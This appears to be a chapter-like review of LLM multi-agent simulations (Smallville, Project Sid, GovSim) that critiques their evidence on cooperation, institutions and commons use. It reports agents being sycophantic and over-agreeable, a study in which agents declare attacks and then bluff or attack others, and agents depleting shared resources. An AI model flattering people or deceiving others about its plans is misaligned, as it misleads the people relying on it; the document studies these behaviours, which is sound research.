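The agents supplied the rest. Isabella invited customers and decorated the café, Maria helped her, and Maria asked Klaus to come along. Park and colleagues call the spread of news, the new relationships and the coordination emergent, though how much of this is due to the agents depends on how far the starting conditions already favoured it. Isabella, for example, ran a café, so she met many people she could invite.

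Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, tested whether much simpler agents could produce such results. He replaced each agent with a formula of two to twelve adjustable numbers, fitted mostly to decisions by the language model DeepSeek, and reproduced eight published simulations, including Smallville. If formulas this simple can produce the town's group-level results, those results don't by themselves show that the agents needed the full architecture.

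Park and colleagues report a single run of two simulated days, which took several days and cost thousands of dollars in model fees, so the repeats by Choi and colleagues are useful. In three ordinary runs, 13, 12 and 13 agents knew about the party, and 8, 6 and 8 came. Awareness was about the same as in 2023 and attendance was higher, but Choi's team had changed the code as well as the model, so we can't tell which was responsible.

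Some of those code changes show how easily an observer could misread the town. Before Choi and colleagues forced the model to reply in a fixed format, its replies often failed and the program fell back on a default action, such as visiting the park. An agent in the park might therefore have been there because of an error. The model's yes-or-no answers about whether to start a conversation were also very sensitive to small changes in the question's wording, so Choi and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 10 instead, which the program converts into a probability.

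In a second set of three runs, the agents read a news article about swine flu the night before the party. Only one, two and one agents came to the café, and in two of the runs Isabella postponed the party. An article about diabetes, tried once, had no such effect, and seven agents came. The agents evidently distinguished an infectious disease from a non-infectious one. However, each agent's swine flu prompt also included a statement that some neighbours had seemed unwell, and an instruction for the model to explain how the news might affect the agent's social interactions. Because these hints were so strong, the size of the drop is weak evidence of how people would respond.

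### An occupied bathroom and a closed shop

In the errors most relevant to finite resources, some agents entered the college dorm's one-person bathroom while someone else was using it. Park and colleagues think the agents assumed it was for several people at once, as dorm bathrooms often are. A few agents also entered shops after they had closed, at around 5 p.m.

When Klaus was told in an interview that the bathroom was occupied, he said he would wait a few minutes or look for another one. But the interview question presented the occupied bathroom as a problem, while in the town an agent had to work out that one occupant left no room for another. The program did not stop an agent that got this wrong from entering.

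Park and colleagues suggest calling the room a "one-person bathroom". This would probably help, but the limit would still exist only in words. A program that counted the people inside and kept the door shut when the room was full would enforce the limit regardless of the model's output. Choi and colleagues had a similar problem when their pilot agents tried to schedule meetings on Zoom, which Smallville doesn't have. They restricted the agents to face-to-face communication and added a reminder to the planning prompts.

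Food in Smallville has the same weakness. A refrigerator becomes empty when an agent uses up the ingredients, but the model supplies the description "empty", and the paper describes no count of what is left. Klaus's answer to an empty refrigerator was to check the pantry, then go shopping or order food, with no mention of the cost. A lake simulated this way would have fish for as long as the model described fish in it. Taillandier and colleagues are concerned more generally that systems like Smallville become inconsistent over long runs when they rely on retrieved text instead of an explicit record of the world's state.

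The bathroom also complicates the idea that agents reveal something about themselves when they break a rule that exists only as text. These agents probably exceeded the limit because they didn't know about it. Before we call agents selfish for overfishing a lake, we need to know whether their prompts stated how much they could safely take.

### Agents that rarely say no

The agents were also unusually agreeable. Mei greeted her husband formally, asked politely about his day and told him it had been good talking to him "as always". Other agents gave Isabella ideas for her party, including a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event, and she rarely refused, even though the ideas didn't fit her character. Over time her interests shifted, and when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

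Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests helpfully. They didn't run the town on a model without it, so this explanation is likely but untested. Researchers were still checking for the problem three years later. The evaluation prompt in *Sentipolis* (2026), a system for simulating agents with emotions, covers whether an agent is "overly polite or sycophantic" and whether its conversation is too formal.

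In Smallville, this agreeableness did Isabella very little harm, since she could accept every suggestion without running out of anything. Agreeable agents that shared a limited stock of fish would preserve it if they accepted a neighbour's proposal to fish less, but they might also accept a proposal to fish more, which could deplete it.

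## Project Sid: hundreds of agents in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players mine a world of blocks and craft what they find into tools. The game keeps an exact count of what each player carries, whereas in Smallville food ran out when the language model wrote that it had. The start-up Altera chose Minecraft for *Project Sid* because it is open-ended and can hold large numbers of agents. The team wanted to know whether a large population of agents could progress towards a civilisation, which it defined as a society with specialised roles, organised government and advances in areas like science, art and commerce.

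An agent can be wrong about what it has even when the game records its inventory exactly. Suppose someone asks a villager what it is eating, and the model answers "a bagel" although the villager has no food. That answer goes into the villager's later prompts, and the villager may stop looking for food. In a group, agents pass such errors on to each other.

### PIANO and the missing pickaxe

In the team's example of an error that spreads, an agent named Abby uses one language-model call to chat and another to choose actions. A second agent, Bob, asks Abby for a pickaxe. The chat call returns "Sure thing!", but the action call returns "explore", so Abby wanders off. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have.

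A single call that produced both the words and the action would fix this. Altera's team thought that this would not scale to agents that also control their gaze, facial expression and separate limbs, and it wanted agents that could answer human players without delay. It built an architecture called PIANO instead, short for Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration. It works as follows:

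1. Ten modules run at the same time, at different speeds. Reflexes use small, fast neural networks, while the module that generates goals reasons more slowly.
2. All the modules read from and write to one shared record, the agent state. They store nothing themselves.
3. A filter, which the team calls a bottleneck, passes part of the agent state to the cognitive controller. Only this module makes high-level decisions.
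4. The controller broadcasts its decision to the other modules, which turn it into words and movements.

If Abby's controller decides to explore, the talking module receives that decision as input for her reply to Bob, so she is more likely to turn him down.

The bottleneck keeps the controller focused on relevant information. It also lets the designers shape an agent's character. For example, they can make an agent very sociable by always letting social information through. But they didn't want speech to match action all the time. According to Altera's *What is Project Sid?*, people also talk about their hopes and dreams, so in some contexts the agents can chat about things unrelated to what they are doing.

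None of the experiments in *Project Sid* tests the controller. The team removed other modules to see what they contributed, but even the stripped-down baseline kept the controller, memory and skill execution. The case for the bottleneck therefore rests on reasoning about the design, and we don't know how often PIANO agents still promised pickaxes and didn't deliver them.

Such failures could be damaging in a larger group. Altera describes a scenario in which a queen delegates the crafting of an iron pickaxe to managers, who delegate it to workers. If a single agent miscommunicates, later actions drift increasingly far from the original goal.

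### Collecting items

Many Minecraft items can be obtained only with the help of others. An agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds, a furnace to smelt the iron for that pickaxe, and a stone pickaxe to mine the iron ore. The number of different items an agent has acquired is therefore a common measure of progress.

The team placed 25 agents too far apart to interact, started them with no items and prompted them to explore and gather. After 30 minutes, each agent had collected an average of 17 different items. Some had fewer than 5, while the best had 30 to 40, about as many as a person with some experience of the game. Much of the difference came from where they started, since an agent in a cave first had to find its way out. Agents collected fewer items without the action awareness module, which compares what an agent expected an action to do with what happened.

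In a longer test, 49 agents collected about 320 different items between them in four hours, roughly a third of all the items in the game, and then the total levelled off. Project Sid presents this as a ceiling on individual progress, but the total includes every item that at least one agent found. It doesn't measure cooperation either, because the agents were again working separately.

These results required GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's newest general model at the time. Agents have since gone further and finished the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports one such success and cites another developer's run from September 2026, in which a language-model agent defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss.

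### The chef and the fifty neighbours

PIANO's social awareness module forms impressions of other agents. To test it, the team put an agent in a room with three characters. One of them, Lila, was affectionate, then annoyed, then affectionate again. A language model scored the agent's written impressions of her from 0 (hate) to 10 (love). The scores followed Lila's mood when the agent had the module, but not when the team removed it.

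The chef experiment tested whether such impressions affect an agent's actions. Over six runs, the chef had bread, cooked salmon and chicken to hand out, and he favoured the characters he thought valued him most.

The result shows only whom the chef favours. His task was to give the food away, so we don't learn whether he would share food he needed himself. The researchers varied the characters' affection but not their hunger, so we also don't learn whether he would feed a friend before a starving critic, which could be dangerous in a famine.

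The team then put 50 agents with distinct personalities into randomly generated worlds for more than four hours, or 12 days in the game. It compared the agents' ratings of each other's likeability with "true" likeability scores, which a language model assigned based on the personality in each agent's prompt. Among agents rated by at least five others, each extra point of true likeability raised the others' rating by 0.37 points. Removing the social modules reduced that increase to 0.16 points and lowered the correlation between the two scores from 0.81 to 0.62, where 1 is the maximum. Agents without the modules could still tell roughly who was pleasant, but their opinions stayed closer to neutral.

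### Thirty villagers choose their jobs

To test specialisation, the team put 30 identical agents in a village for 20 minutes. The agents all had the same goal, the same personality and the same memories of where to find farmland, a pasture, a forest, a cave full of ore and the town hall.

Every 5 to 10 seconds, the program gave each agent a summary of what the others were doing and prompted it to choose a subgoal. GPT-4o then labeled each agent with a role based on its subgoals, taken in sets of five. The agents became farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and mostly kept these roles. Without the social awareness module, their roles were much alike and kept changing.

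The team measured the variety of roles by their entropy, which in its standard form is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents in role $i$. If all 30 villagers farm, $H$ is 0. If they split evenly into six roles of five agents each, $H$ is $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58. The village without the module had less varied roles by this measure.

Some of the stability came from an instruction in the prompt to keep the same subgoal unless the agent had none or had already accomplished it. If the agents without the module received the same instruction, it can't fully explain the stability, because their roles didn't last. Some of the variety in roles may have come from how GPT-4o labeled them. One agent labeled "engineer" had the subgoal of building a more automated farm, and the team acknowledges that "farmer" would also have been correct.

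The agents' actions are better evidence, because they don't depend on how a model describes a subgoal. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, fishers crafted fishing rods, guards made fences, and artists picked flowers. Most of these actions were largely confined to one role. The roles also changed with the villagers' common goal. Scouts and strategists appeared when the team asked for a military society, and curators and collectors appeared when it asked for an artistic one.

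*Project Sid* doesn't report whether specialisation made the village richer. In a human economy, a full-time blacksmith depends on trading tools for food. Altera says it has used trade to measure progress, but the paper gives no results on trade, so we can't tell whether these villagers came to depend on one another.

### The tax vote

The tax experiment studies how agents follow and change a collective rule. Twenty-five villagers, called constituents, have different occupations and start with some possessions. The constitution requires them to pay a 20% tax into a community chest every tax season. Three other agents, called influencers, try to sway opinion, and an election manager in a remote location handles the vote. Each run lasts 20 minutes.

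| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 min | Five tax seasons, two minutes apart. In each, agents have 20 seconds to pay. |
| 5 min | Constituents and influencers give their views on the constitution. |
| 6 min | The election manager turns these views into proposed amendments. |
| 7 min | Constituents vote yes, no or abstain on each amendment. |
| 8 min | The election manager counts the votes and rewrites the constitution. |
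| 10 min | All agents receive the new constitution. |
| 10–20 min | Five more tax seasons under the new rules. |

Before the change, constituents paid about 20% on average, whichever side the influencers were on. The team had left out police because they would have been complicated to build, so nobody punished an agent that kept everything. In several runs, one villager who worked as a guard chose to stand watch over the chests.

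The influencers had more effect on the vote. In one run with three anti-tax influencers, the constituents approved cutting the tax rate to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. A villager who starts with 100 items and gathers nothing more would have about 33 left after five payments of 20%, but about 62 after five payments of 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose after the vote.

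The team ran each version four times with anti-tax influencers and four times with pro-tax ones:

| Version | Payments with anti-tax influencers | Payments with pro-tax influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Full architecture, constitution can change | Fell | Rose |
| Full architecture, constitution frozen | Stayed the same | Stayed the same |
| Baseline architecture, constitution can change | Rose | Rose |

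In the most informative control, the constitution was frozen. The influencers argued just as they did in the other runs, and the constituents still gave feedback, but tax payments didn't change. So in the other runs, the influencers changed behaviour by getting the written law changed, which villagers then followed, rather than by persuading villagers to ignore the tax.

In the baseline, which lacked the social, goal and grounding modules, tax payments rose after the vote even when the influencers opposed taxes. The full architecture evidently helped opinions pass from influencers to voters and into law. But the team removed several modules at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

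The new tax rate also came from the researchers. An anti-tax influencer's prompt included the belief that the rate "should be around 5-10%", and the villagers adopted that range. A pro-tax influencer's prompt gave a figure of at least 25%. The experiment therefore shows how a number given to three agents can become law for 25 others.

The tax experiment provides much less evidence about whether agents would pay a tax that hurt them. The paper doesn't describe any public spending from the chest or any villager going hungry after paying. The agents' prompts also included the constitution, so their payments may reflect instruction tuning more than concern for the village. Agents have more at stake in experiments where they write their own rules for a scarce commons.

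### Memes and a planted religion

The largest simulation the team analysed had 500 agents and ran for two and a half hours. About 200 of them started in six towns, and the rest were scattered across the countryside between them. A language model generated most of their personalities at random. The exceptions were 20 priests in the town of Meadowbrook, whose prompts made them eager to convert others to Pastafarianism, a real parody religion devoted to the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

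To find memes, the team used a language model to summarise the agents' goals over two hours and extract common themes, such as "eco", "dance" and "meditation". The team then searched each agent's goals for those words. Environmental themes were popular in Woodhaven, and pranks in Clearwater. Agents in the countryside produced fewer memes each than agents in the towns, and the team concludes that memes need a certain population density to spread.

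This was only one run, though, so the differences between towns might not appear in a second. One difference, the talk of ecology in Woodhaven, may have arisen because every agent's starting memory placed that town in a forest. The method also defines culture loosely. Its list of themes includes "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", the model's name for an error in which agents relied too heavily on one material.

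To track the spread of religion, the team searched the agents' speech. An agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" counted as a direct convert, and one that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" counted as an indirect convert. Both groups were still growing after two hours. The religion also reached other towns as priests and converts travelled.

These keywords measure exposure better than belief. A villager who told a priest to stop talking about the Spaghetti Monster would count as a direct convert. Agents could move up from indirect to direct convert but never back down, so the total number of converts could not fall even if everyone lost interest. The run shows that a small group of persistent agents can spread its vocabulary through a large population. To show conversion, the researchers would need further evidence, such as villagers who began to preach without a priest nearby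 or gave up something for their faith.

The team also ran simulations with more than 1,000 agents but didn't analyse them. These simulations overloaded the Minecraft server, and agents sometimes stopped responding. A villager might therefore have ignored a priest because it was unconvinced or because it had stopped responding.

### How much of the civilisation was supplied

Altera's definition of a civilisation requires a high level of institutional development. In each experiment, the researchers provided much of that development before the agents started.

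| Feature | What the researchers supplied | What the agents added |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | A common goal and the locations of farmland, ore and other resources | Different subgoals, and actions to match |
| Law | The constitution, the tax, the voting procedure and influencers with preferred rates | Opinions, votes and payments |
| Culture | Personalities and named towns | Shared themes that varied from town to town |
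| Religion | An existing doctrine and 20 priests | Repetition of its vocabulary, and its spread to other towns |

The agents made real contributions, especially in how identical villagers divided labour. The experiments show agents operating institutions, but a civilisation also has to create them. The villagers never proposed a tax where none existed or invented voting.

*Project Sid* acknowledges that its agents lack innate drives such as survival, curiosity and community, and the team believes that a society cannot develop without them. The agents also lack vision and spatial reasoning, so they are poor at building things together. In the specialisation experiment, the prompt forbade them to become builders.

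The most important limitation the team acknowledges is that its agents can't show how democracy, money or systems of communication might arise from nothing, because their language models learned from human writing. Larger populations and longer runs, such as the 15-day simulations with several companies' models in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), don't remove this problem, since a model trained on text about parliaments can't invent one independently. Researchers can still study which familiar institutions a group adopts, and whether the group sticks to them when resources run short.

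Publicity for the project has been less cautious than the paper. Prosus (2025), a technology investor, called it the world's first agent civilisation and said its 1,000 agents completed tasks more effectively together than individually. The paper contains no such comparison, and the team set aside its runs of that size. Altera itself had found that agents advanced through Minecraft's technologies most efficiently when they communicated less and concentrated on their own goals, but that agents that did so too much failed at tasks that required collaboration.

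### From Minecraft to spreadsheets

The company no longer focuses on simulated societies. Its founder, Robert Yang, closed his laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in December 2023 to work on Altera, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital humans' in a virtual world*. PYMNTS's *Is 'Shortcut' the New Excel?* reports that the company was first called LyfeGame, then Altera.AL, then Fundamental Research Labs, and that it had moved beyond games by late 2024. The company turned to agents that operate ordinary computer programs, and in 2025 it released Fairies, a desktop assistant, and Shortcut, an agent for spreadsheets. That August, Prosus announced a funding round that brought the company's total to more than $40 million.

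Nico Christie, a co-founder, told PYMNTS that the company still wanted to build a framework for large organisations of agents that do office work together, and expected this to take many years. For now, its agents cooperate on a smaller scale. In *The Excel AI Revolution Has Started*, a guide for Shortcut's customers, Christie (2026) suggests using several agents in parallel to plan and review the work, but letting only one at a time change the workbook.

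## A shared stock that can be used up

The villagers in *Project Sid* voted on a tax but had no shared stock they could use up. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), in which five agents each decide how much to take from a common-pool resource that regrows. Researchers still use GovSim and its variants to test newer models.

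### One month at the lake

In the main scenario, the agents are five fishermen, John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke, who share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. All five run on the same language model and use the Generative Agents architecture without its detailed daily plans. A month runs as follows.

1. Each agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons.
2. The program removes all the catches at once. If they add up to more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish unit by unit at random until none are left.
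3. A mayor announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it freely in a group chat.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. Otherwise the run ends after twelve months. The agents always make their first catch before their first conversation, which matters a great deal.

The prompt contains these rules, a payment of $1,000 per ton, and the goal of optimising income "in the long run over many months", but not the number of months. It also includes a worked example in which the five fishermen take a total of 30 tons from a stock of 90. Piatti and colleagues tried to word the instructions so they wouldn't push the agents towards cooperation or greed.

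Two other scenarios use the same numbers. In one, shepherds share a pasture of 100 hectares, and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the other, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of the water. All the agents have equal rights to the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) changes that by letting one agent seize whatever remains in the pool.

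### The limit, and how to score a run

The sustainability threshold is the largest amount that the group can take now without leaving a smaller stock next month. If $h(t)$ is the stock at the start of month $t$ and $g$ is the rule for regrowth, then

$$f(t) = \max\{x : g(h(t) - x) \ge h(t)\}$$

Because the fish double, the threshold is half the stock. The agents can take 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 each, and 40 tons from a lake with 80, or 8 each.

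Piatti and colleagues score each run in several ways. Survival time is the number of months that the stock lasts, and the survival rate is the share of runs that reach month twelve. Efficiency compares the group's total catch with the most it could have taken sustainably. With $R_i$ for agent $i$'s total catch and $T = 12$ months, their formula simplifies to

$$u = \min\left(1, \frac{\sum_i R_i}{T \cdot f(0)}\right)$$

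where $T \cdot f(0)$ is 12 × 50, or 600 tons. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' total catches:

$$e = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2n \sum_i R_i}$$

with $n = 5$ agents. Over-use is the share of individual catches that exceed one agent's part of the threshold.

None of these scores is enough alone. If five agents each take 20 tons in the first month, their equality score is perfect, but they destroy the lake's stock. Their efficiency is 16.7%, since they caught 100 tons out of a possible 600, so an efficiency near 17% means that the group failed in the first month.

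### Working the fishery by hand

At 10 tons each, the agents take 50 tons, the other 50 double, and the lake is full again. They can repeat this every month, and each agent ends the year with 120 tons. At 12 tons each, the lake is empty in month three:

| Month | Stock at start | Catch | Left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

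The group has caught 160 tons, for an efficiency of about 27%, and each agent has 32 tons instead of 120.

After a single month of overfishing, an agreement on a fixed catch can fail even if every agent keeps it. Suppose the agents take 12 tons each in month one and then agree on 10. The stock falls from 80 tons to 60 to 20, and the lake is empty in month four. They would have to cut their catches to 8 tons each to hold the stock at 80, or to 6 tons each for a month to refill the lake.

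If the other four always take 10 tons, a patient, selfish John who doesn't know which month is the last should take 10 tons too. If he takes one extra ton from a full lake, next month's stock is 98 tons, and he must then take two tons less than usual for the lake to refill. Emptying the lake at once would bring him 60 tons, half of the 120 he could catch in a year by taking 10 a month.

But if the other four take 20 tons each in the first month, he does worse by holding back. He gets 10 tons, then about 4 of the 20 tons available after regrowth, when he could have taken 20 in the first month. For patient agents, GovSim is therefore closer to the Stag Hunt than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because their main reason to overfish is fear that the others will. An impatient agent, or one that knows when the game ends, also has greed as a motive.

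### Which models kept the stock alive in 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario. The table gives the survival rates of the models that reached month twelve in at least one run.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
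| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

All the other models scored zero, including GPT-3.5, Llama-3-70B and the two smaller Claude 3 models. Most of them used up the resource in the first month, before the agents had talked to each other.

The best average was 53.3%, but results varied widely between scenarios. Two models sustained the fishery in every run, but no model did well in all three scenarios, even though they pose the same mathematical problem. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents need to track only fish, whereas the pasture involves both grass and sheep. This doesn't explain the results for Claude 3 Opus, which did slightly better on the pasture than at the fishery and ruined the river in the first month of every run.

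Surviving also did not guarantee an efficient catch. GPT-4o's fishermen caught only 71 tons each over the year, about 6 tons a month, while GPT-4-turbo's caught 109.

### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues tested whether a cooperative group could cope with a selfish member. They let four GPT-4o agents manage the resource for three months, then added a fifth whose prompt described someone who just wanted to make money, would break rules to do so and didn't care if the fish died out.

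With a newcomer in the group, the survival rate across the three scenarios fell from 53.3% to 33.3% and equality from 94.4% to 71.7%. Every fishery group survived, but no pasture or river group lasted the year. The river groups survived only 3.4 months on average, so they had almost no time to win the newcomer over.

In one fishery run, the newcomer took a large catch in month four and then cut back after the others objected, even though it had been instructed not to care. The change may be partly due to the agreeableness that Park and colleagues saw in Smallville.

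### Knowing the limit

To find out why most models failed, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four tests outside the simulation, with 150 questions per test in each scenario, and compared the scores with survival times. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in survival time that a straight-line relationship with the test score accounts for.

| Test | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Work out next month's stock from this month's catches | 0.69 |
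| Choose a catch alone, with no discussion | 0.92 |
| Work out the limit, given that everyone takes the same | 0.76 |
| Work out the limit without that assumption | 0.82 |

Piatti and colleagues interpret the last test as a measure of whether a model can form beliefs about the other agents, and conclude that this ability is important for survival. But the test measures it rather indirectly. The question is almost the same as in the third test, without the sentence about equal catches, so a model can pass by assuming equal shares without predicting anyone's behaviour. Stronger models also tend to be better at many things, so a correlation across models doesn't show which ability preserved the fish stock.

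Piatti and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, and the program filled in the correct limit. The sentence was based on universalisation, the moral test of asking "What if everybody did that?", which people use when they judge behaviour in social dilemmas. Average survival time rose by four months, each agent's total catch by 29 units and efficiency by 24 percentage points.

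In the fishery, Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Claude 3 Haiku went from collapsing in the first month to surviving every run. On the pasture, however, Llama-3-70B still lasted only one month with the sentence.

The universalisation sentence combines a moral idea with a number, and the number may account for much of its effect. GPT-4o's fishermen averaged 6 tons a month under the ordinary prompt, which includes a worked example of five fishermen taking 30 tons, or 6 each. When that sentence added a limit of 10, they averaged nearly 10. The first match could be a coincidence, but agents in *Project Sid* also adopted a tax rate that the researchers had put in a few prompts. A cleaner test would compare agents given only the moral idea with agents given only the number.

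### The 2025 repeat and newer models

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery simulation with eight of the original models, three runs each. Each model passed or failed as it had before. GPT-4o's fishermen caught 71 tons each, as in the original. Universalisation again kept several weak models from failing, but not the two small Llama-2 models.

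Among the models new to GovSim, DeepSeek-V3 survived every run with 99.5% efficiency. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but scored perfectly with the universalisation sentence. Translating the instructions into Japanese made little difference.

Curvo and colleagues also mixed models, which shows how far good fishers can carry bad ones:

| Group | Average survival time (months) |
|---|---|
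| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 |

In a published conversation from one mixed group, Luke, run by GPT-4o-mini, has caught 20 tons. John, run by DeepSeek-V3, proposes a limit of 10 tons each, and Luke agrees. That limit may be too high. If the other four agents had taken 10 tons each, the stock would be down to 80 tons, and the right limit would be 8 tons each.

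Something like this may have caused the GPT-4-turbo group to run out of fish. A group that takes 60 tons in the first month and then 10 tons per agent each month runs out in month four, close to the 3.7 months observed. About 69% of this group's catches were above the limit, which also suggests a shared mistake and not just one greedy member. DeepSeek-V3 agents, by contrast, sometimes fished below the limit to let the stock recover. Groups with three or more GPT-4o-mini agents nearly always used up the fish before any agent could speak.

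The newest scores come from a harder variant. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen 3.5 122B and Mistral Large 3. Each of five agents needs 7 units of fish a round and can save any surplus. An agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings leaves the game for good. Rehm mainly studies agents that write their own laws, but the runs without laws can be roughly compared with the 2024 results.

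| Lake | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Runs that lasted with nobody starving |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 units | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Capacity falls to 65 | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Capacity falls to 56 | 20.0% | 0.0% |

In the original fishery, the 2024 models had an average survival rate of 20%, so 72.5% is a large improvement. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Rehm's agents can starve and a run counts as lasting if even one of them remains. Most of the eight models are among the smaller ones their makers offer, so the strongest current models may do better.

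A full lake can supply 50 units a round and the five agents need only 35, yet somebody starved or the lake collapsed in almost half the runs. In runs where the lake shrank, agents had to save early for the coming shortage, and very few groups did. With a final capacity of 56, the lake alone could not have fed all five agents for the whole run, so the zero in the last row is due to the environment as well as the models.

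### What talk adds

Agreements between agents in GovSim are not binding. An agent can agree to take 10 tons and then take 20, although the mayor will announce it. To measure how much talking helps, Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four models with survival rates above 10%. Over-use rose by 21% according to the paper's introduction and by 22% according to its results. These are differences in percentage points, since averaging the scores for each model and scenario gives a rise from about 24% to 45%.

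Part of the rise may come from how the team counted over-use. In the main runs, Claude 3 Haiku's five agents emptied the lake in the first month, after five catches, so the share of catches counted as over-use in any run should be a multiple of 20%. The paper reports 35.71%, with no variation between runs. Curvo and colleagues found 100% over-use for Llama-3-70B, compared with 39% in the original paper. The original scores for runs with talk therefore look too low, while those for runs without talk appear to fit the formula.

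GPT-4o's fishery shows the effect of talk more clearly, because its groups survived the full year with or without it. Over-use rose from below 1% with talk to 32% without it. On the river, GPT-4o's groups lasted 9.2 months with talk and 2.4 without. But Qwen-110B's fishing groups lasted longer without talk, 10.2 months compared with 6.6. Across all four models, removing talk shortened survival by about a month, which was not statistically significant. Talk clearly changed how agents fished, but the evidence that it preserved the resource is weaker.

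The conversations suggest that talk helps by letting agents agree on a common limit. In most conversations, the agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one, and they rarely reproached one another. GPT-4-turbo classed 54% of their remarks as negotiation (the introduction gives 62%), 45% as information and 1% as relational, a category that covers excuses and punishment.

Agents find it hard to reach a common number without talking, even when they try to predict one another. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested GovSim without talk and without the universalisation sentence. The total gain was 207 when each agent predicted the others' actions and chose its best response. It was 400 when each agent worked out a division of the task from the shared situation and its own public role.

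Yuan and colleagues argue that predicting each other backfires for copies of one model, because they all make the same prediction and respond to it in the same way. In a fishery, for example, five agents might each expect the others to hold back and decide that it is safe to take more. Reasoning about others doesn't help much unless it leads the agents to the same plan.

### Friendly and hostile fishermen

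If agents overfish partly because they fear the others, they should fish less when they expect goodwill. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this by adding statements about pairs of agents to the prompts. Each statement describes how favourably the two agents regard each other, how far they trust each other's claims, or how they respond to each other's proposals. Every agent sees all the statements, and the rules of the game stay the same.

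In groups of three fishermen, testing four models on three kinds of relation gave twelve comparisons between all-friendly and all-hostile groups. The friendly group had the higher combined score for sustainability in eleven, and the difference was statistically clear in ten. The two unclear cases both involved Qwen-3-32B.

Compared with saying nothing about relations, telling agents they are friends helped some models and hurt others, so these results don't show that designers should do it. In groups of five, GPT-4.1's score hardly changed, while Llama-3.3-70B's rose by up to 41 points, depending on which pairs had a stated relation. Even telling agents that their relations were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons. Much of the gap between friends and enemies may therefore come from hostility lowering scores.

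Friendliness can also make agents agree too easily. Shen and colleagues had three models debate multiple-choice questions, with prompts that described how they respond to one another's opinions. In one team, when the agents disagreed at first, they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer in 11% of cases if they were hostile and 32% if they were friendly. Friendly fishing agents might agree on 12 tons as readily as on 10.

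### Lying about the next move

GovSim's mayor reports every catch, so agents can lie about their plans but not about what they have taken. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studies announced plans in a game where twenty GPT-5-mini agents build industry and military force and can attack their neighbours to steal productive capacity. Industry and unsupported military force use up a shared biosphere, and if it runs out, everyone loses. The agents' prompts include the false statement that green energy can restore the biosphere.

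In some runs, agents could announce whether they would attack next turn, and whom. These declarations cut the share of runs ending in extinction from 40% to 7% and left more of the biosphere intact. But the number of attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%.

When agents had no permission to lie, 44% of their declarations didn't match what they then did, and this rose to 65% when they had permission. Most mismatches were bluffs, where an agent threatened an attack and didn't carry it out, or diversions, where it attacked someone else. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4–2% of declarations.

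Bhandary and colleagues count any mismatch between what an agent announces and what it does as a lie, which is a strong word for some cases. For example, they count an agent that honestly announces an attack and then changes its mind when the situation changes. Permission to lie raised the rate by 21 points, which suggests that some of the extra mismatches were deliberate. The 44% rate without permission is harder to interpret.

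Agents in this game rarely break promises of peace, which is more encouraging for a fishery, where the dangerous lie is a false promise to limit one's catch. But an agent that breaks a promise of peace in this game may provoke a counter-attack, whereas GovSim's fishermen can only complain when one of them breaks a promise.

### Unable to foresee, or unwilling to care

Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models failed because they couldn't simulate the long-term effects of their actions on the group. The weakest models fit this explanation, since they often failed even the basic calculations. The agents' response to universalisation also supports it, because an agent that gave no weight to next month's fish would have no reason to respond to a warning about them.

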